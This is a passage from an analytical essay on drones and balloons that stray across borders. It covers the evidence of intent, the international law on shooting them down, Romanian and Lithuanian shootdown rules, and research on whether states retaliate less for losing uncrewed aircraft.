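By the next day, President Gitanas Nausėda had said that it was most likely a Russian drone meant for Ukraine that Ukrainian electronic warfare had diverted, according to The Moscow Times' *Drone Downed in Lithuania Was Russian and Likely Aimed at Ukraine* (2026). Meduza's *Ukrainian electronic warfare apparently knocked a Russian attack drone off course* (2026) adds that it was a Gerbera, the type that had entered Poland, and that it carried an explosive device. Lithuania treated this armed Gerbera as a stray, although its foreign minister had called the mostly unarmed group over Poland a deliberate strike. The two judgments can be consistent because a warhead is not necessarily a sign of hostile intent towards the country where the drone lands. A drone needs one to attack Ukraine but not to test Lithuania's radars.

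A drone entered Moldova on 8 September 2026, the day President Volodymyr Zelenskyy was leaving the country for a royal funeral in Oslo. Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, said afterwards that a drone had nearly hit Zelenskyy's plane. Meduza's *Norway’s prime minister says Zelensky’s plane nearly collided with drone* (2026) reports that Støre's office then said nobody knew how close the drones had come, and that it was unclear whose drone it was or whether the incident was deliberate. According to the Moldovan defence ministry, as relayed by a Ukrainian news digest, a drone provisionally identified as a Shahed attack type entered the country at about 4:20 p.m., crossed into Romania and later fell in a field near a Moldovan village. The same digest quotes an unnamed source in Zelenskyy's office who called the talk of danger an exaggeration.

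The wandering track fits a lost drone better than an attempt to assassinate the president, and the timing is weak evidence of an attempt because Russia launches drones at Ukraine almost every day. Still, an attempt would be so serious that investigators should check for one even if it is unlikely. It would help to know whether Russia knew when the plane would leave and whether the drone had a radio link that let someone steer it.

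### The Chinese balloon of 2023

A machine on a spying mission can also be off course. On 28 January 2023 a Chinese balloon entered American airspace over Alaska. It drifted across western Canada, re-entered the United States over Idaho on 31 January and passed over Montana, where the US Air Force keeps nuclear missiles in silos. An American F-22 shot it down off South Carolina on 4 February.

China's foreign ministry said the balloon was a civilian airship, used mainly for weather research, and that westerly winds had carried it far off course because it could barely steer. The US State Department replied that the balloon had antennas that could probably collect and locate radio communications, and solar panels large enough to power several sensors, which are unusual equipment for a weather balloon.

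China's claim that the balloon was for weather research was very probably false, but its claim that wind had blown the balloon off course was probably true. American officials told The Washington Post that they had watched the balloon since its launch from Hainan, an island in southern China, and that it had seemed to be heading for Guam, a US territory with large military bases, until unusual winds apparently took it north. General Mark Milley, then the most senior American officer, told CBS in September 2023 that the balloon's motor could not push against the winds at that height. He was also highly confident that it had collected no intelligence over the United States. If the Guam account is right, China meant to spy on American bases in the Pacific but did not mean to send the balloon over Montana.

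The US government therefore had to work out what the balloon was for and whether anyone had planned its path. Public attention went mostly to the first question, partly because China had lied about the balloon's purpose. The secretary of state, Antony Blinken, postponed a visit to Beijing, and China declined a call from the American defence secretary after the shootdown. If China had admitted that the balloon belonged to its military, its claim that wind had blown the balloon off course would have been easier to believe, but China would have had to confess to a spying programme.

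### Why a true claim of accident is hard to believe

A state will say that its drone crossed a border by accident whether the drone got lost or was sent on purpose. Because the claim is about equally likely in either case, by Bayes' rule it barely changes the odds that the crossing was deliberate. Economists call such statements cheap talk.

An act is more informative if a guilty state would lose more by it than an innocent one, as with handing over flight data. In the worked case, the estimated probability of an accident was 31% after twenty mostly unarmed drones crossed the border. Suppose that an innocent state would hand over the stored routes 30% of the time and a guilty one 2% of the time. If the data arrive and match the wrecks, the odds of an accident rise fifteenfold and the probability rises to 87%. If the state refuses, the probability falls only to 24%, because most innocent states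 would refuse too. Even an innocent Russia would have reason to refuse, since the routes would reveal launch sites, targets and ways around air defences to a country that arms Ukraine.

A state that hands over forged data risks being caught if the other side can check them. Poland has its own radar tracks, and a false route would have to match them. ICAO checked the KAL 007 tapes in much the same way, but only after Moscow had hidden them for years because proof of an accident would have undermined its claim that the airliner was spying. Data from the accused state help only when that state wants others to believe it is innocent.

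A state can support its claim that a crossing was accidental without revealing secrets. It can pay for damage, admit ownership within hours or move its routes farther from the border, which the neighbour can verify by radar over the following weeks. Ukraine's admissions were credible partly because they embarrassed Ukraine and gave Moscow material for its accusations against the Baltic states. Ukraine also had no obvious reason to test the air defences of countries that support it, so its neighbours were already strongly inclined to believe the crossings were accidental.

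Frequent real accidents also help a state that probes, because each stray drone that a government accepts as innocent makes the next false claim of an accident more plausible. A careful state would send one drone on a night when hundreds were already in the air. Bayes' rule cannot identify that drone as a probe. Only a pattern over many nights might reveal the probing, for example if drones kept flying over the same radar site while the jamming moved elsewhere.

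Russia risked little by offering consultations after the Polish incursion, because it could have talked for months without disclosing anything. Poland could have tested the offer by asking for the stored routes of particular drones, identified by the serial numbers on their wrecks. It would have learned little from a refusal, but it would have lost almost nothing by asking.

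## What may a state lawfully do to a machine that crosses its border?

A state may destroy a foreign military drone over its own territory even if the drone entered by accident, so Poland did not have to determine whether the drones that entered its airspace in September 2025 were lost before it shot some of them down. When governments argue about such shootdowns, they usually disagree about where the drone was. The operator's intention matters more for what comes next, especially whether the state may use force against the country that launched the drone.

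### Why the protection for airliners does not cover military drones

Article 3 of the Chicago Convention bars state aircraft from flying over another state's territory without authorisation. It treats aircraft used in military, customs and police services as state aircraft. Classification depends on use, so a shop-bought quadcopter becomes a state aircraft when a soldier flies it on duty.

ICAO applies Article 8, the rule on pilotless aircraft, to both remotely piloted drones and those that are "programmed and fully autonomous", a reading its Assembly endorsed in 2004. A drone therefore gains no additional right to cross a border by being autonomous.

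States adopted Article 3 bis of the Chicago Convention in 1984, after the loss of KAL 007, and it took effect in 1998. It requires every state to refrain from using weapons against civil aircraft in flight and, if it intercepts one, not to endanger the people on board. A state may still order a civil aircraft to land if it has entered without permission. The article does not change states' rights under the UN Charter, including the right of self-defence.

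Article 3 bis does not protect military drones, which are not civil aircraft and carry nobody. Whether it protects civil drones is less clear. Read literally, its ban on using weapons covers a stray survey drone as much as a Boeing, but the rest of the article was plainly written for aircraft with crews and passengers. Crewed military aircraft also fall outside Article 3 bis, but by custom states usually warn them and give them a chance to leave or land, unless they seem about to attack. Romania did this for a lost Ukrainian Su-27 in 2022.

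The protection for airliners works only if someone recognises the aircraft as an airliner. The Soviet command thought it was destroying an American RC-135, so Article 3 bis would probably not have saved KAL 007 even if it had existed in 1983. Air defence crews on NATO's eastern border now risk a similar mistake, because a light aircraft with a dead radio can look much like a slow propeller drone on radar.

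### Uncrewed vessels in the territorial sea

A coastal state has less freedom to act against a vessel. Under the 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, a foreign ship keeps its right of innocent passage unless it does something harmful, such as practising with weapons. It may stop if force majeure (an outside force it cannot resist) or distress makes it necessary. An uncrewed boat whose engine has failed might therefore still be in innocent passage while it drifts. An underwater drone has to surface and show its flag, so one that drifts in submerged cannot claim innocent passage.

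The coastal state may take the necessary steps to stop a passage that is not innocent. But if the intruder is a warship, the state may demand that the ship leave at once and may claim compensation from the flag state for any damage, but it may not board or seize the ship.

Lawyers disagree about whether an uncrewed vessel can be a warship. Article 29 of the Convention defines a warship as a ship of a state's armed forces that bears the marks of its nationality, has a commissioned officer in command and is "manned by a crew" under military discipline. Read literally, the last requirement excludes a boat with nobody on board. Others argue that the definition goes back to a 1907 treaty meant to stop states from sending out armed merchant ships that no government answered for, and that an officer and crew on shore serve this purpose just as well.

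The second reading seems better for remotely piloted boats, because they do have a crew, only in a different place. It is harder to defend for a boat that steers itself while a few technicians watch it and dozens of others. CNAS expects a growing share of uncrewed systems to be autonomous by the 2030s, so this problem will come up more often.

In peacetime, a navy's uncrewed survey boat has immunity whether or not it is a warship, because the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea gives other government ships on non-commercial service the same immunity as warships. It must be a ship, however, and the Convention does not define that word. Immunity also does not always deter seizure. In 2016, China seized an American underwater glider that the United States said was immune.

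### Whether a mistake is still a breach

The UN International Law Commission's 2001 Articles on State Responsibility set out the general rules. They are not a treaty, but courts regularly rely on them. A state commits a wrongful act when conduct attributable to it breaches one of its obligations. Intention matters only if the particular obligation makes it relevant, and the ban on unauthorised state aircraft does not mention it. A state whose military drone strays into Estonia is therefore in breach unless it has an excuse.

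The obvious excuse is force majeure, which covers an "irresistible force" or an unforeseen event, beyond the state's control, that makes it materially impossible to comply with its obligation. The International Law Commission's commentary gives the example of bad weather that drives a state aircraft into another country. Jamming looks similar, because nobody in Kyiv can bring back a drone that has lost its position.

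A state cannot use this excuse, however, if the situation is due to its own conduct or if it accepted the risk. Ukraine chose to send large numbers of drones past known jammers close to a border. Its excuse was fairly good for the strays of March 2026 but weak by the time Estonia had counted 39 entries, and it never covered route-planning mistakes. Russia's excuse for the entries into Romania is at least as weak, after about three years of drones straying from its attacks on the Danube ports. Even a state with a valid excuse may have to pay for the damage.

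Distress excuses someone who breaks a rule because there is no other reasonable way to save their own life or the lives of people in their care. The Su-27 pilot could probably have relied on it, but a drone's operator could not, because nobody is on board.

A state in breach has to stop, offer assurances if the circumstances call for them, and repair the harm. The injured state may respond with countermeasures, such as suspending some of its own obligations, but these may not involve force. If Russian crews deliberately steered a Ukrainian drone into Latvia, Russia would be responsible for the intrusion, but Latvia would have to prove that they had done so.

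### When a crossing becomes an armed attack

Article 51 of the UN Charter preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Article 5 of the North Atlantic Treaty, NATO's promise of mutual defence, also requires an armed attack. A state that wants to hit the launch site as well as the drone has to show that an armed attack has occurred.

The International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, set the threshold for an armed attack in *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986). The United States had armed rebels against Nicaragua's government and claimed to be defending Nicaragua's neighbours. The Court distinguished armed attacks, "the most grave forms of the use of force", from lesser uses of force. Sending armed bands across a border could be an armed attack if its scale and effects went beyond "a mere frontier incident". The Court found it difficult to call raids from Nicaragua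 into Honduras and Costa Rica an armed attack, singly or together, because it had so little information about their circumstances and possible motives.

In the same judgment, the Court held that American reconnaissance flights over Nicaragua had violated its sovereignty. A drone that enters a country and leaves without hitting anything would naturally be classed the same way, as a violation of sovereignty.

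*Oil Platforms* (2003), between Iran and the United States, came closer to the problem of a weapon that steers itself. In October 1987, during the Iran-Iraq War, a missile hit the Sea Isle City, a tanker under the American flag, in Kuwaiti waters. The United States blamed Iran and attacked Iranian oil platforms three days later. The Court held that a state claiming self-defence has to prove the attack, and that the evidence of Iranian responsibility was insufficient. It added that a missile fired from more than 100 kilometres away could not have been aimed at that particular ship and had only been programmed to hit some target in Kuwaiti waters. It also found that the United States had not shown that whoever laid the mine that struck another tanker, the Bridgeton, specifically intended to harm American ships.

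On this reasoning, the drone that hit the Auvere power station was not an armed attack on Estonia, and it probably would not have been one even if it had killed somebody. William Taft, then the US State Department's legal adviser, criticised the judgment in 2004 and denied that self-defence requires proof of a specific intention to harm the victim. The United States also denies that an attack must reach a certain gravity to justify self-defence. Taft has a point about weapons fired into a crowded sea, because whoever fires them accepts that they may hit anyone. A drone sent to a Russian oil port is different because it had a definite target in another country.

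The Court left open the possibility that the mining of a single warship could justify self-defence, and in both cases it considered whether several small incidents might together amount to an armed attack. A proven series of probes with armed drones might amount to one, but dozens of accidental crossings should not.

A state's right to shoot down a drone over its own territory does not depend on any of this. Some lawyers treat the shootdown as policing the state's own airspace and others as small-scale self-defence, but both reach the same result. The difference matters once the drone has flown back across the border, because firing a missile after it would then use force in another state's territory.

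Russia accuses Estonia of letting Ukraine use its airspace. Under the UN General Assembly's 1974 definition, a state commits aggression if it allows another state to use its territory for aggression against a third, but failing to stop a drone is not the same as allowing it in. LRT's *Lithuania doesn't allow Ukraine drones to use its airspace* (2026) reports that Lithuania says it has never given such permission. Ukraine is also defending itself against an invasion, so its strikes on Russian ports are not aggression. Even so, an agreed corridor would have made it much harder for the Baltic states to claim that they were outside the war.

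### Who may order a shootdown in Romania

International law lets each state decide who gives the order to fire. Romania has written the most detailed new rules. Its interim president signed them into law on 19 May 2025, after the Constitutional Court unanimously upheld them, according to Romania Insider's *Romania enacts law allowing military to down unauthorized drones* (2025). The version of the bill that the lower house of parliament passed that February sorted intruders by type (Camera Deputaților, *Lege privind controlul utilizării spațiului aerian național*, 2025).

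| Intruder | What Romanian forces may do | Who may order it |
|---|---|---|
| Crewed aircraft off its permitted flight because of weather, a fault or lost bearings | Contact, instruct and intercept it, but not fire | For interception, people whom the Supreme Council of National Defence names |
| Other crewed aircraft | Also fire warning shots, then destroy it if it still disobeys | People whom the Council names |
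| Crewed foreign military aircraft that attacks or prepares to | Destroy it without those steps | People whom the Council names, or the interceptor's pilot if under attack |
| Drone that crosses the border illegally | Take control of it, disable it or destroy it | Commanders whom the heads of the military and security institutions name |
| Missile or other flying object | Destroy it | People whom the Council names |

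A lost crew receives help, but the drone rules contain no exception for faults or lost bearings. This makes sense because nobody can talk a drone on a stored route back onto its course. Destruction is still the last resort, and protecting human life takes priority. Oddly, the bill ruled out tracer ammunition for warning shots, although KAL 007's crew apparently never noticed the non-tracer rounds that a Soviet pilot fired.

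The Supreme Council added a distinction on 25 September 2025. Marica, in *Mission commander to decide on downing intruding military drones*, reports that the mission commander decides on drones and hostile military aircraft, while the defence minister decides on unidentified civilian aircraft or drones. A commander therefore has to know roughly what the object is before knowing who decides. Identifying a drone on radar at night may take longer than the drone needs to reach a town.

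Pilots who have permission to fire on a drone may still decide not to. On 13 September 2025 a Russian Geran drone circled over Romania for about 50 minutes, followed by two F-16s. The pilots had permission to shoot but held fire after judging the risk to people and property below, according to the Romanian Ministry of National Defence's *Assessment of the incident produced by the penetration of a Russian drone*. The drone then left for Ukraine.

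Popescu (2026) reports in *F-16 downs drone in Romania's airspace for first time* that Romania first destroyed a drone over its own territory on 24 July 2026, when an F-16 hit it with a missile above an uninhabited area near Padina, in Buzău county. According to Dumitrescu (2026), in *Romanian Air Force shoots down three drones in three consecutive days*, Romania shot down another drone on each of the next two days, the last over its territorial waters.

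The opposition party AUR voted against Romania's law on shooting down drones. Koler, one of its deputies, says that the party has nothing against shooting down Russian drones but that the law removes Romania from decisions about force on its own soil (Buciu 2026, *Eduard Koler (deputat AUR)*). NATO's air command did say that the fighters in the first shootdown were under its command and control (The Jerusalem Post, *Romania shoots down drone in airspace incursion for first time*). But Anghel (2025) writes in a defence ministry magazine article, *Legea pentru doborârea dronelor, adoptată de Camera Deputaților*, that Romania hands over only the forces it assigns to a mission and that the ministry can take them back.

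Koler's objection looks overstated. Under the bill, NATO's planning documents determine who may order an interception, but the power to order fire comes from Romanian decisions. However, the ministry gave commanders named in operational plans the power to order fire on drones. If those plans include NATO's, an allied officer could give the order.

### Lithuania, Poland and the people below

On 23 September 2025, Lithuania eased its rules on shooting down drones. Previously its soldiers could fire only at aircraft used as weapons in a prohibited zone. LRT's *Lithuanian military gets legal powers to shoot down drones in peacetime* (2025) reports that the defence minister may now order force against drones in any prohibited or restricted zone. An "authorised person" may also give the order, according to SpaceWar's *Lithuania eases rules on shooting down drones* (2025). A Reuters report in The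 Star, *Lithuania authorises army to shoot down drones violating its airspace* (2025), says more broadly that the power covers any drone that violates the country's airspace. The difference is small in practice, because the chief of defence can have a restricted zone activated at once.

The new power did not lead to quick shootdowns. By 27 May 2026 neither Lithuania nor its allies had shot down any of the drones that had entered Lithuanian airspace, according to LRT's *Lithuania ready to shoot down aircraft violating airspace, says president* (2026). Italian fighters destroyed one near Kaunas that September.

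The opposition politician Mariusz Błaszczak told a radio station that Poland's operational commander made the decision to fire in September 2025 and was under immense pressure because prosecutors were reviewing soldiers' use of weapons, 300polityka (2025) reported. Błaszczak was attacking the government, so he may have exaggerated the pressure, but the legal risk to an officer who has minutes to decide is a fair concern. A law signed in January 2026 lets Polish naval and military aviation units use weapons to defend critical infrastructure, themselves or other Polish forces, including in international waters of the Baltic, according to Polskie Radio's *New Polish law expands military powers to secure Baltic Sea* (2026).

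Poland's defence ministry also drafted a law in 2025 to let its forces intercept Russian drones over Ukraine without prior NATO or EU consent, according to Euromaidan Press' *Poland wants to shoot down targets over Ukraine*. Ukraine could lawfully ask for this help as part of its self-defence. But Poland would then be using force in the war itself, a much bigger step than policing its own airspace.

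The duty to people on the ground also comes from the European Convention on Human Rights, to which all these countries belong. In *Ergi v. Turkey* (1998), its court required states to plan security operations so as to minimise the risk to civilians. Estonia waited until the drone of 19 May 2026 could fall safely. Latvia did not fire at the drones near Rēzekne, and one then hit an oil depot there. Holding fire can therefore harm civilians too, so a commander has to weigh a known danger from debris against a guess about where the drone is going.

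Lithuania's parliament also approved compensation in June 2026 for people whose property the military damages, LRT's *Lithuania to compensate for damage caused by military when downing drones* (2026) reports. Lrytas' *Seimas po svarstymo pritarė teisėtai panaudotos karinės jėgos padarytos žalos kompensavimo sistemos* (2026) describes a bill under which owners can claim for direct property losses within three years, but cannot claim for distress. Lithuania also pays for damage that allied forces cause lawfully, which would cover a case like the Polish house that a Dutch missile hit. The state may recover the money from whoever made the use of force necessary. That could work against a smuggler, but a foreign government would plead immunity in a Lithuanian court, so Lithuania would have to claim from Russia or Ukraine directly.

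## Are states less likely to retaliate when the aircraft lost has no crew?

Neither Russia nor Ukraine responded with force when NATO aircraft shot down their drones in 2025 and 2026. One explanation is that governments have little reason to fight over an aircraft with no crew. Erik Lin-Greenberg, an MIT political scientist, has probably done the most to test this explanation.

### Why a lost machine is easier to ignore

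*Remote Controlled Restraint* (Lin-Greenberg 2019) compares Russia's responses to two shootdowns near Turkey's border with Syria. In October 2015 Turkey shot down a Russian drone that had strayed into its airspace. Moscow denied losing any aircraft and took no visible action. A month later Turkey shot down a Russian attack jet, and the pilot died. According to the paper, Russia then bombarded Turkish-backed rebels, hit a Turkish supply convoy in Syria, sent warships to the Mediterranean and imposed sanctions.

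Lin-Greenberg (2022) gives two reasons for the difference in *Wargame of Drones*. Officials retaliate partly to prevent the next attack and to avoid looking weak, and both aims seem less urgent when they have lost only a machine. Deaths also make people angry, so they want to punish the other side and will take bigger risks to do it.

A government can also keep quiet about losing a drone more easily. During the Cold War the United States generally refused to acknowledge the drones it lost over communist countries, even when those countries paraded the wreckage through their capitals. It could not stay silent after the Soviet Union captured the U-2 pilot Gary Powers in 1960, and a summit between President Eisenhower and Nikita Khrushchev collapsed. A captured pilot can also prolong a crisis. When Pakistan captured an Indian fighter pilot in February 2019, India reportedly threatened missile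 strikes, and Pakistan released the pilot before India carried them out.

Deaths do not always lead to retaliation. North Korea killed 31 Americans when it shot down a US reconnaissance plane in 1969, and the United States mobilised a large force but never struck. The deaths of 269 people on KAL 007 led to sanctions and protests. The claim is only that retaliation is less likely when there is no crew. Two incidents like the Turkish ones cannot prove even that, because the drone and the jet differed in much more than whether they had a pilot.

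### Seven games about a lost aircraft

Lin-Greenberg therefore ran the same imaginary crisis several times, changing one detail. In November 2017, 28 people with military experience played in seven teams of three to five. About half had worked in air defence or with drones. In the scenario, Katunia shoots down an American reconnaissance plane over Dakastan, an American ally, and the wreckage falls in Katunia. Each team acted as a military planning cell and had 30 minutes to write a response for a senior commander.

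Each team was randomly assigned to lose one of two aircraft. Four teams lost an unarmed Predator drone. The other three lost an MC-12, a crewed plane that does a similar job, and all four people on board died.

All three teams that lost the crewed plane recommended military strikes, and none of the four that lost a drone did. Two of the crewed-plane teams also planned to send troops into Katunia to recover the bodies. The drone teams mostly thought recovering the wreck was not worth the risk, and their players joked about it. One player, whose team agreed that "we are not going to war over a Predator", asked where to bury the survivors.

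Lin-Greenberg says that seven games are too few for statistical inference, but the probability of getting this result by chance is easy to calculate. If three of the seven teams would have recommended strikes whatever the type of aircraft, chance would put exactly those three in the crewed group about 3% of the time, since there are 35 ways to choose three teams out of seven. The result is quite strong evidence for such a small experiment, at least about how American officers plan.

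However, the crew died in every game with a crewed aircraft, so the games cannot separate the effect of deaths from the effect of having people on board. The games also had no one playing Katunia, which might have reacted badly to even a mild response.

The mild responses also had risks. One drone team proposed sending fighter escorts with future drones and threatening strikes if Katunia fired again. Another ordered a show of force near the disputed border. Both plans would probably put American pilots within range of the missiles that had just destroyed a drone, so the next aircraft shot down could have a crew.

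### What surveys add

Surveys can fill the gap in the evidence about deaths because they can vary what happens to the pilot. Lin-Greenberg described a rival shooting down an American reconnaissance aircraft in international airspace and asked people to choose a response, ranging from no action to an airstrike on the missile site. Respondents read that the aircraft was either a Global Hawk drone or a U-2 whose pilot was killed, captured or rescued.

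The figures below are for 78 military officers and 1,609 members of the American public. The public's figures combine two versions of the question, one with a weak rival and one with a strong rival.

| What happened | Officers who chose a show of force or an airstrike | Public who chose a show of force or an airstrike | Public who chose an airstrike |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot died | 81% | 47% | 27% |
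| Rival captured pilot | 68% | 50% | 21% |
| US forces rescued pilot | 53% | 36% | 16% |
| Drone, no pilot | 37% | 20% | 8% |

Public support for retaliation was 27 percentage points higher when a pilot died than when a drone was lost, and still 16 points higher when the pilot came home safely. People seem to object to an attack that could have killed an American, whether or not it did. The officers' answers followed the same pattern, but each group had only about 20 officers, and the difference between the rescued-pilot and drone groups was three people. In a larger survey of 158 officers, which Lin-Greenberg reported with the wargames, respondents also wanted a milder response to the loss of a drone than to the loss of a crewed aircraft, even when the pilot had survived.

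The difference may be smaller outside the United States. CNAS's *Drone Proliferation and the Use of Force* describes a 2016 survey of 259 Americans and 263 Indians, recruited through an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and 656 people with an interest in defence. The survey asked whether, after a rival shot down one of their country's military aircraft, they would shoot down the next military aircraft, crewed or not, that the rival flew into disputed territory. Among the Americans, 64% would do so after losing a crewed aircraft and only 23% after losing a drone. The respondents with an interest in defence answered much as the Americans did. The Indians were much more willing than the Americans to escalate over a drone, and their answers for drones and crewed aircraft did not differ significantly.

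CNAS suggests that Indians are more used to cross-border violence because of Kashmir. This is a guess, but it is worrying for eastern Europe, where the public has lived beside a war for years and might react more like the Indian sample than the American one. Respondents who had served in the military were also more willing than others to escalate over a drone, but not over a crewed aircraft. CNAS thinks they may see the attack itself as hostile, even if nobody dies.

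### The Global Hawk over the Gulf of Oman

The best-known real test came on 20 June 2019, when Iran's Revolutionary Guards shot down a US Navy Global Hawk, an unarmed surveillance drone worth about $130 million, near the Strait of Hormuz. According to the US government, this was the third attack on an American drone in two weeks. Houthi forces in Yemen had shot down a Reaper on 6 June, and Iran had fired at another on 13 June and missed.

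The United States and Iran disagreed about where the drone was. The United States Institute of Peace collected their statements. An American general said the drone was about 34 kilometres from the nearest Iranian land and had never entered Iranian airspace. In *Letter dated 20 June 2019 from the Permanent Representative* (2019), published by the United Nations, Iran placed the drone at 25°59′43″ N, 57°02′25″ E, which it said was inside its airspace. Its foreign minister, Javad Zarif, said that Iran had recovered wreckage from its territorial waters. A week after Iran's letter, the United States sent the Security Council a map of the drone's flight path in *Letter dated 27 June 2019 from the Chargé d'affaires a.i* (2019).

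National airspace ends 22.2 kilometres from the coast, so even on the American account the drone was only about 12 kilometres outside it, a distance a Global Hawk covers in little more than a minute. The limit moves farther out to sea if it is measured from the baseline on Zarif's map, which had a strip of internal waters behind it. Iran said it had radioed the drone repeatedly, but Military.com's *CENTCOM* (2019) quotes an American spokesman who knew of no attempt to warn any US forces or headquarters.

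American officials were less certain in private. RNT Foundation's *Drone Shoot Down* (2019) quotes a New York Times report in which a senior official described concern that the drone, or a crewed American plane, had entered Iranian airspace at some point. The foundation also repeated a suggestion that Iran had lured the drone into its airspace by spoofing, but no public evidence of that has emerged.

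President Trump planned to strike three Iranian sites on the night of 20 June but called off the operation at a late stage. He said he stopped it ten minutes before the strike was due, after a general told him that 150 people would die. Fortune (2019) quotes him as saying, "I didn't think it was proportionate" to the loss of an unmanned drone. He had already said that a person on board would have made "a big, big difference".

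That is almost exactly Lin-Greenberg's argument, but there were other reasons for calling off the strike. Trump suspected that someone "loose and stupid" had fired without proper authority, and Vice President Mike Pence said he was not convinced that Iran's leaders had approved the shot. The official quoted by The New York Times said that doubt about the aircraft's position was one reason. Trump had also campaigned on ending wars. It is impossible to say which reason mattered most, and Trump had some interest in giving the most humane one.

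The United States did retaliate in other ways. Trump authorised a cyberattack on the computers that controlled Iranian missile launchers when he called off the strike, Axios (2019) reported, and his government added sanctions. Iranian officials said the cyberattack failed, according to CFR's *Attack on Iranian computer systems* (2019). The United States also responded without force when it lost a Reaper over the Black Sea in 2023.

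The Global Hawk case is usually counted as evidence of restraint, but it barely qualifies, because the American government came within minutes of killing perhaps 150 people in response to the loss of a drone. If nobody had asked about casualties, or if the estimate had been 15, the case might now be cited as an example of the loss of a drone leading to war.

### Why drones may multiply incidents

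Iran claimed to have shown restraint too. Amir Ali Hajizadeh, who commanded the Guards' aerospace force, said that an American P-8 patrol plane with 35 people on board had also entered Iranian airspace and that Iran had chosen not to shoot it down. Janes reported that the US military confirmed a P-8A was close to the drone. If Hajizadeh told the truth, the drone's lack of a crew helped save lives, but it may also be why Iran fired.

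Sceptics worry that states are readier both to send drones and to shoot them down. UNIDIR (2023), the UN's disarmament research institute, warns that armed drones may make leaders readier to use force because drones seem less risky to the state that sends them. In the CNAS survey, all three groups were more willing to send drones than crewed aircraft into disputed territory when the chance of losing the aircraft was 50%. They were also more likely to approve of shooting down a rival's drone than its crewed aircraft, though the difference was not significant among Indians. Among the Americans, 72% would shoot down a drone in disputed territory, compared with 45% for a crewed aircraft.

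Lin-Greenberg expected this too and tested it with a different scenario. An attack aircraft approaches a base that American and allied forces use in the Middle East and does not answer the radio. Rival aircraft have already done this five times in the past week, though never so close. Of the 39 officers who read about a drone, 20 would have shot it down, compared with 4 of the 39 who read about a crewed jet. Among 303 members of the public, the shares were 36% for the drone and 9% for the crewed jet.

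Much of the difference came from how the officers read the intruder's intentions. When they explained their answers, 59% of those facing a drone mentioned hostile intent or a need to defend the base, compared with 36% of those facing a jet. In a similar scenario in Lin-Greenberg's wargames, all three teams facing a crewed jet looked for innocent explanations, such as a broken radio or a pilot who was defecting, lost or in distress. Two of the four teams facing a drone briefly questioned its intent, and one of them discussed whether it was lost or malfunctioning.

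Silence is weaker evidence of an attack from a stray drone than from a crewed jet, because a drone flying a stored route has nobody on board to answer. A fighter pilot on one team pointed out that warning shots don't work on drones for the same reason, and the team went straight from intercepting the drone to shooting it down.

### Israel, Iran and Syria, 10 February 2018

On 10 February 2018, an Israeli helicopter shot down an Iranian drone that had flown from a base in central Syria into northern Israel. Israel then sent jets to attack the drone's control vehicle at the base, and Syrian air defences shot down one of them, an F-16. Its two crew members ejected over Israel, one with serious injuries. Israel responded by bombing Syrian air defence batteries and Iranian positions in Syria. The Syrian Observatory for Human Rights, a war monitor, counted at least six dead among Syrian soldiers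 and their allies.

Lin-Greenberg uses the bombing as evidence that states react more strongly to losing crewed aircraft. Israel reportedly destroyed about half of Syria's air defences that day, even though the crew had survived. In contrast, Israel did nothing when Sudan said it had shot down an Israeli drone in 2015. An Israeli intelligence officer told Lin-Greenberg that "nobody cares when a drone is lost".

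This reading is correct but incomplete. Iran did not retaliate for its drone, and the heaviest bombing came only after Syria had hit the jet. But the jet was there only because the drone had crossed the border and Israel had sent pilots to attack the place it came from. The theory is about how a state responds to losing a drone, while this exchange grew out of Israel's response to finding one.

The drone probably crossed the border deliberately. Israel said in April 2018 that it had been carrying explosives for an attack, while Syria's allies had said it was on a routine flight against Islamic State. A drone that crossed by accident could still lead to the same exchange if the government whose airspace it entered concluded that it was an attack and struck the launch site.

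### Danger per incident and number of incidents

People who call drones stabilising and people who call them dangerous are often answering different questions. One is how likely a particular shootdown is to lead to fighting. The other is how many shootdowns there will be. The expected number of retaliations depends on both:

retaliations = flights across the border × P(shootdown) × P(retaliation after a shootdown)

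The surveys give rough values for the last two factors. The officers' figures are based on the 57% who chose an airstrike after a pilot's death and the 21% who did so after the loss of a drone.

| Respondents | Crewed aircraft | Drone |
|---|---|---|
| Officers | 10% × 57% = 6% | 51% × 21% = 11% |
| US public, Lin-Greenberg's surveys | 9% × 27% = 2.5% | 36% × 8% = 2.9% |
| US public, CNAS survey | 45% × 64% = 29% | 72% × 23% = 17% |

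The officers were more willing to shoot down a drone than a crewed aircraft, but less willing to retaliate after losing a drone. The first effect is larger, so a drone flight is almost twice as likely as a crewed one to end in a retaliatory airstrike. Among the public in Lin-Greenberg's surveys, the two effects cancel out. The drone is clearly safer only in the CNAS survey, where retaliation meant shooting down another aircraft, not bombing a missile site.

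These products are crude because they treat survey answers as probabilities, and because the officers were asked about an armed intruder in one case and an unarmed reconnaissance plane in the other. The samples are also so small that the drone would have come out slightly safer if four more officers had been willing to shoot down the crewed jet. Still, the table shows that restraint after a loss, which is fairly well supported, is not enough to make drones safer overall.

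The total risk also depends on the number of flights. At the officers' rates, ten drone flights would lead to about as many airstrikes as 18 crewed flights. At the CNAS rates, a state that replaced its crewed flights with drones would have to fly about 1.7 times as often to face the same risk as before. Drones are cheap enough that a state could easily do so, whereas nobody would send thousands of crewed bombers past Estonia to attack the same oil ports every few days.

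Even if uncrewed aircraft cause more incidents, many of these end with a wreck in a field, and a hundred of those may be better than one dead pilot. Lin-Greenberg accepts that drones lead states to use force more often, but told MIT News in November 2025 that the resulting confrontations "are not necessarily escalating". The record since then is consistent with that, at least over NATO territory. But the publisher of Lin-Greenberg's *The Remote Revolution* (2025) goes too far in claiming, in its summary, that the findings prove conclusively that drones are far less destabilising than people commonly argue. The risk per shootdown could fall while the total risk rises, and a short record is unlikely to include rare disasters.

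### From remotely piloted aircraft to strays

The finding that states seldom retaliate for the loss of an uncrewed aircraft should apply even more strongly when the aircraft has strayed across a border. In the wargames and in Lin-Greenberg's survey about lost aircraft, the American plane had a right to be where it was, in allied or international airspace, whereas the owner of a stray knows that its aircraft did not. Ukraine apologised after a Romanian fighter shot down its drone over Estonia, and Russia could hardly justify retaliating for drones that it had not admitted losing.

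None of the experiments asked how a government would respond if a stray killed people in the country it entered. The deaths at Przewodów in 2022 did not lead to fighting, but Poland and Ukraine were on friendly terms, and Poland soon learned what had happened. A similar accident between hostile states would remove the main reason for restraint, which is that no one has died.

The political setting also matters. The officers who assumed hostile intent knew only that a rival's aircraft kept approaching the base, whereas the Baltic governments could see Ukrainian attacks on nearby Russian ports and had a ready explanation for each crossing. A government without that knowledge would probably behave more like the officers.

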